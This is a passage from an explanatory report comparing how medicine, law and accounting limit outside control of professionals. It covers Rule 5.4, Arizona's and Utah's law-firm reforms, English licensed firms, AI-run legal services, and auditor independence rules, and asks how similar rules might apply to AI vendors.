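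The result depends heavily on the assumption, because a simpler analysis that didn't use the bans found almost no effect. Lammers also didn't measure whether patients did better. Still, the study suggests that a rule meant to protect physicians' judgment can slow the spread of useful software. The bans may also have protected physicians from some monitoring, since Lammers notes that electronic systems help hospitals monitor them.

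A better test is to compare states that changed their rules with states that did not. Idaho's medical board, for example, formally rejected the ban in 2016. Suppose the price of an office visit there rose from $100 to $112 over the next five years, while in neighbouring states that kept their rules it rose from $100 to $109. The rule change might then account for about $3 of the increase. Researchers could make the same comparison for waiting times or the number of physicians in rural counties. They will have another chance in 2029, when Oregon's new restrictions start to apply to older arrangements.

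### What an AI version might cost

A ban on AI vendors would do the most damage if it let only physicians own AI companies, as bans on corporate medicine do with medical practices. US digital health start-ups focused on AI raised about $7.7 billion in 2025. If each of the roughly one million US physicians invested $1,000 in such companies, they would raise $1 billion. Physicians could not replace outside investors, so the rule would leave them with fewer and worse tools.

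A rule about control would cost less, but it could still hurt small practices. Suppose a vendor had to spend $500,000 a year on records, audits and lawyers to prove compliance. A vendor with 50,000 physician customers could recover this by charging each an extra $10 a year. One with 1,000 customers, perhaps selling a tool for rural clinics, would have to charge an extra $500. Some small vendors would leave the market, and the largest would face less competition. A state could reduce the problem by requiring less auditing of smaller vendors.

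Hospital chains might gain the most. A large chain can build its own AI system, and if the new rule copied the old exemptions, nobody would check whether that system favoured the chain's own specialists and laboratories. An independent practice that couldn't afford a good tool might then join the chain to get one. If the practice's prices then rose by 17%, as studies found for office visits, a $120 visit would cost about $140. Winegarden's warning about management companies would then apply to software too, because the rule would push physicians toward an employer with more power over them than any vendor has. The simplest way to avoid this is to hold hospitals that build AI systems to the same rules as vendors.

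The Cicero Institute's argument that delay harms patients also has some force here. A physician in a town with no specialists may be better off with a sponsored assistant than with none, even if the sponsor's drug appears a little too often in its answers.

### Rules on steering needn't limit supply

Supporters of regulation can reply that a state can forbid steering without deciding who may own or sell the software. Some states already take this approach with hospitals. Colorado lets hospitals employ physicians but forbids them to control a physician's judgment, require referrals only within the hospital, or pay physicians in ways that artificially increase treatment. Texas relaxed its ban starting in 2011, partly to draw physicians to rural areas, but hospitals that use the exception must protect physicians' independent judgment and provide a way to complain about interference. The Source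 on Healthcare similarly suggests allowing employment as long as safeguards protect clinical decisions.

Each of Colorado's three conditions could apply to an AI vendor. The vendor could sell to anyone and raise money from anyone, but it could not override physicians, favour its affiliates' products or charge a fee that grows with the practice's bills. Nobody seems to have shown that these conditions work in hospitals, so a state that adopted them should also collect the prescribing data needed to find out.

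The wording would matter. The FTC's staff objected to a Florida bill that would have barred lay companies from "control" over how an optometrist provided services. They warned that "control" could cover a shop's opening hours or its credit card system, although neither affects the quality of an eye test. A rule against "influence" by software could also be too broad if it covered the order of an alphabetical list. A ban on taking money for a product's place in the list would be much clearer.

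Physicians might still be able to afford an assistant that had no sponsors. OpenEvidence's 2025 revenue comes to at most $250 for each American physician who used it. A rural practice with three physicians could replace its share for at most $750 a year, although OpenEvidence's investors expect it to earn far more in future. If a state banned only paid placement and still allowed labelled advertisements, the assistant could remain free.

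## How lawyers and accountants limit outside control

American lawyers have a ban much like medicine's, and since 2020 two states have replaced or waived it and published figures on the results. England and Wales have licensed law firms with lay owners for longer. Accountants let outsiders own part of a firm but strictly limit an auditor's financial ties to a client. These professions offer some evidence on whether banning lay companies protects clients better than regulating them.

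### Model Rule 5.4

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association, publishes model rules of conduct that states adopt with changes. Rule 5.4 protects lawyers' independence. As Quimbee's *Model Rule of Professional Conduct 5.4* summarises it, a lawyer may not:

1. share legal fees with a nonlawyer;
2. form a partnership with a nonlawyer if any of its work is the practice of law;
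3. let someone who recommends the lawyer, or pays the lawyer to act for another person, direct the lawyer's professional judgment;
4. practise in a for-profit company if a nonlawyer owns any of it, is an officer, or has the right to direct or control the lawyers' judgment.

The third item limits control and does not concern ownership. For example, when a liability insurer pays a lawyer to defend a driver, the insurer may not tell the lawyer to drop a useful expert witness to save money. The fourth mainly limits ownership, but its last words also make a right to control unlawful even if it is never used, much as California's attorney general treats unused removal clauses in medicine.

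A company that sells a research tool to lawyers usually falls outside all four items. It takes no share of the fees, owns no part of the firm, and neither recommends the lawyer nor pays for the client's case. That changes if the vendor also sends lawyers clients. The Illinois State Bar Association considered a for-profit service that charged clients a fixed fee for traffic and petty criminal cases and paid the lawyer a portion. Its Opinion 25-02, which appears in *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 5.4 Professional Independence of a Lawyer*, found that a lawyer who took clients from the service would break the state's rules. Only the lawyer would be in breach, though, because bar discipline, like medical boards' discipline, doesn't reach an unlicensed company.

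Like the medical ban, Rule 5.4 has a history of professional self-interest. In May 2026 the ethics lawyer Lucian Pera told a Utah court committee about research on the rule's protectionist roots, including the legal services that motoring clubs provided before it existed (Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026)). Critics also blame the rule for keeping out money and technology that could make legal help cheaper. Two Minnesota law professors argue that firms with lay owners would help people who can't afford a lawyer now, in an article abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Adams & Matheson on Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms* (2026). APRL, an association of lawyers who specialise in professional ethics, argues in its *Report Regarding Proposed Revisions to ABA Model Rule 5.4* (2024) that lawyers can stay independent when nonlawyers are involved. Most states remain unpersuaded, and Tennessee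 decided in October 2026 to keep lay investors out (O'Brien's *Tennessee decides against non-lawyer investors owning firms* (2026)).

### Management companies reach law firms

Investors have begun to get around the ownership ban with the same structure they used in medicine. The partners of a law firm move its technology, premises, marketing and support staff into a management company, sell investors a stake in that company, and pay it a fee, while the lawyers still own the firm. In 2025 Burford Capital, a large funder of lawsuits, said it wanted to buy minority stakes in such companies, and the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte confirmed that it had held early talks with outside investors.

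Rule 5.4 forbids fee sharing, so these companies need to charge a flat fee or their costs plus a margin, not a percentage of what clients pay. This is a weak safeguard because a flat fee can be set just as high, as in the invented medical practice.

Lawyers have one protection that most physicians lack. Another ABA rule, 5.6, forbids agreements that stop a lawyer from practising after leaving a firm. Partners who dislike the management company can leave and take willing clients with them, so an investor who presses them too hard may lose most of the investment's value. This probably protects lawyers' judgment at least as well as the ownership ban does. But the rule wouldn't stop the management company from choosing the firm's AI tools, perhaps from a vendor that the same investor owns.

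### Arizona's licences

Arizona took the opposite course. Its Supreme Court voted in 2020 to abolish Rule 5.4, and in 2021 it began licensing alternative business structures, which are law firms with lay owners. Each firm must have an Arizona compliance lawyer who is responsible for seeing that it follows the rules. A committee checks whether the firm's governance will let its lawyers act independently and in clients' interests, and the court makes the final licensing decision.

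The number of licensed firms rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in April 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025). The Arizona Supreme Court's *Annual Report of the Committee on Alternative Business Structures* (2025) shows that the court granted 51 licences in 2024 and refused none. That year the State Bar took action against two licensed firms and two compliance lawyers, for faults such as misleading advertising, improper fee agreements and poor supervision. All four received reprimands or probation and kept working.

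*Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) concluded from figures like these that harm to consumers was minimal. Eight months later, Arizona Republic reporters who interviewed clients and read court files found more than a dozen licensed firms accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. The accusations included illegal automated calls and a scheme that, according to Alabama prosecutors, treated car accident victims as a commodity. At least half of the firms did business in other states, and some worked more like call centres that passed cases to other lawyers. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) summarises the series.

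The two accounts are compatible, because Engstrom and colleagues relied on published disciplinary orders for their evidence of harm in Arizona, and a client in Alabama may not know there is an Arizona regulator to complain to. Several committee members also earn money advising firms that apply for licences, according to the Republic, which is awkward for a system meant to control conflicts of interest. The state's chief justice, Ann Timmer, told the newspaper that the court lacked the capacity to monitor licensees all the time. In 2024 the programme had three staff of its own and some part-time and outside help.

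The Arizona Supreme Court tightened its rules in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) reports that firms must now provide legal services themselves, not just refer clients. Under the court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026), a licence must also benefit people in Arizona "at least in part", which a national firm could arguably satisfy with a handful of local clients. A California law signed in October 2025 limits fee-sharing between the state's lawyers and out-of-state firms that have lay owners.

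### Utah's experiment

Utah's Supreme Court created a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which approved companies could operate under waivers while officials watched for harm. Some got a waiver of Rule 5.4, and some could also deliver legal services through nonlawyers or software, which Arizona's licences don't allow.

Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, counted 76,216 services up to January 2024 and nine complaints of actual harm, such as a wrong legal result or an unnecessary purchase. That is one complaint for every 8,468 services. They report 14 complaints in total but give a rate that implies 19. Three audits found no material harm. But lawyers or their staff delivered most of the services, and a person whose will is badly drafted may never find out.

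In 2023 the court narrowed the programme to companies that aim to serve people who can't get legal help, and the number taking part fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 by April 2025. The low complaint rate evidently wasn't enough to keep the wider version going. The trial runs until August 2027.

| | Arizona | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| What the state changed | Abolished the bans on lay ownership and fee sharing | Waived those bans, and for some companies the ban on nonlawyers practising law |
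| Firms or companies taking part | 19 in 2022, 136 in April 2025 | 39 in 2022, 11 in April 2025 |
| Official record of harm | Two firms and two compliance lawyers disciplined in 2024 | Nine complaints of harm in 76,216 services |
| What the record may miss | Clients in other states who never complain in Arizona | Mistakes that clients can't recognise |

### England and Wales, and the comparison nobody has made

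England and Wales allowed nonlawyers to own law firms in the Legal Services Act 2007, and regulators issued the first licences in 2011. More than 1,000 firms now hold one. Each licensed firm must appoint one person to answer for its legal work and another for its finances, and the regulator must approve nonlawyers with large stakes. Under the act, a nonlawyer with an interest in the firm must not do anything that causes or substantially contributes to a breach of its lawyers' professional duties. Rule 5.4 has no such provision. The act's provision is the nearest existing model for a duty on AI vendors that steer professionals.

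Lawyer ownership does not guarantee honesty either. In 2023 the solicitors' regulator shut down Axiom Ince, a firm whose main owner was a solicitor, after about £60 million of clients' money went missing.

Licensed ownership with duties has a slightly better record than the ownership ban. Nobody has shown that it harms clients more than ordinary practice does, and it gives regulators a company to discipline. Investors are already finding ways round the ban, which has not been shown to protect clients. The most important missing figure is how often licensed firms harm clients compared with other firms. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that she had yet to see data on this.

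Even a careful study might not settle the matter yet. Suppose researchers searched the court files of 100 licensed firms and 100 similar lawyer-owned firms, and found serious accusations against 12 licensed firms and six lawyer-owned ones. If both kinds of firm were equally likely to face such accusations, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in seven.

The harm that Rule 5.4 is meant to prevent would also not show up in accusations. An investor who wants cash this year gains when an injury firm settles quickly, even if a client would have received more by waiting. The client sees only a cheque and a lawyer's recommendation to take it, so may have no reason to complain. Private equity firms and litigation funders own a growing number of Arizona's licensed firms, many of them in injury work, so researchers should compare how soon cases settle, and for how much,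 at these firms and at others.

### AI companies that run law practices

In 2025 England's solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. The client must approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for what it produces. Small debt claims give a vendor little room to steer the work toward its own commercial interests, so Garfield is a better test of whether AI legal work is accurate than of whether it puts the client's interests first.

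Arizona has also licensed AI companies. Eudia, a start-up that sells AI to corporate legal departments, opened a law firm there in 2025. In June 2026 the state's committee recommended a licence for the legal arm of Casium, which uses AI to prepare visa applications. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of Casium Legal, LLC* (2026) records a condition that the firm's compliance lawyer review its policies every six months. The committee had set the same condition for the accounting firm KPMG's new law firm. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of KPMG Law US, LLC* (2025), the lawyer must write a report and keep it, but the condition doesn't require sending it to anyone. An approver employed by the company may offer little protection, as the case of Practice Fusion's chief medical officer showed.

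The court can also take a licence away. In February 2026 it refused to renew the licence of LegalSifter Law, the legal arm of a company that sells AI for reviewing contracts. The Arizona Supreme Court's *Alternative Business Structure Application of LegalSifter Law, LLC* (2026) records only that the firm didn't meet the renewal requirements, so other AI companies can learn little from it.

Most legal AI has operated outside these programmes. Utah authorised three companies whose services combined software with some lawyer involvement, and one service with little or no lawyer involvement, which never launched. According to a draft report in the Utah committee's papers, capable AI reached consumers directly in 2025 without anyone's permission. The draft proposes exempting legal software from the ban on practising law without a licence if it carries certain disclaimers. Companies already use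 similar disclaimers to tell users that the tool isn't giving legal advice and can make mistakes, but these don't disclose who pays the company.

A licence also doesn't cover a vendor that only sells tools to independent lawyers. As in the Cicero Institute's bill for medicine, the duties apply to companies that practise, so a company that only influences practitioners can avoid them.

### What bar guidance says about AI

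The ABA's main guidance for lawyers who use generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. It applies the existing rules as follows:

- **Competence:** lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits, and check its output as closely as the task requires.
- **Confidentiality:** they need a client's informed consent before entering that client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.
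- **Candour:** they must correct any false statements or invented citations that reach a court.
- **Supervision:** managers must set policies and train staff.
- **Fees:** lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually spend.

Texas ethics opinion 705, issued in February 2025, addresses many of the same issues as the ABA's opinion. Neither opinion tells lawyers to ask whether a vendor earns money from what its software recommends. The ABA does suggest looking into a vendor's credentials, security and system for detecting conflicts, but those conflicts are among the law firm's clients.

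Checking the output doesn't fill this gap. Suppose a tool suggests expert witnesses and puts those who pay the vendor at the top of the list. A careful lawyer could confirm that every expert on the first screen is well qualified and never see a better one on the third.

Litigation offers one check that medicine lacks. If a research tool leaves out an important case, the other side's lawyer has a strong incentive to find it, and is more likely to do so with a different tool. No one does that checking when a lawyer drafts a will or a lease. Bar associations could cover both kinds of work by telling lawyers to ask vendors whether anyone pays to appear in the results.

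### Auditors and their clients

Accountants also restrict ownership, though less strictly. Most US states require certified public accountants to own a majority of any firm that audits accounts. Private equity firms have met this requirement by splitting accounting firms in two. Accountants keep the part that signs audits, while investors buy into a second company that does the tax and consulting work and supplies the audit firm with staff, offices and technology. EisnerAmper did this in 2021, and larger firms, including Grant Thornton and Baker Tilly, followed in 2024. This is the friendly physician arrangement, with the important difference that a separate set of rules covers conflicts of interest.

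An auditor of a company listed on a US stock market may not own shares in that company, charge it a fee that depends on the audit's result, or sell it certain other services, including bookkeeping and legal work. An investigator doesn't have to show that any of these affected the audit. The rules apply whoever owns the audit firm, and they can extend to its affiliates, so a private equity fund that buys into a split firm may have to stop the auditors from auditing other companies it controls. The rules also stop KPMG's law firm from advising companies that KPMG audits.

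Regulators doubt that the rules fit split firms well. In 2022 the acting chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that outside investment could threaten auditors' independence. In 2025 the ethics committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants asked for comments on revising its independence rules for split firms. There is still little evidence on whether audits get worse after a private equity deal.

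Accountants already had good reason not to rely on ownership rules alone. Arthur Andersen belonged entirely to its partners when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but it did not change who may own audit firms.

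However, someone has to check that people follow fixed rules about money. In 2000, an SEC-ordered review at PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules, most involving financial interests such as shares. The firm's own monitoring had missed them, but investigators could easily count them once they compared people's investments with the list of audit clients.
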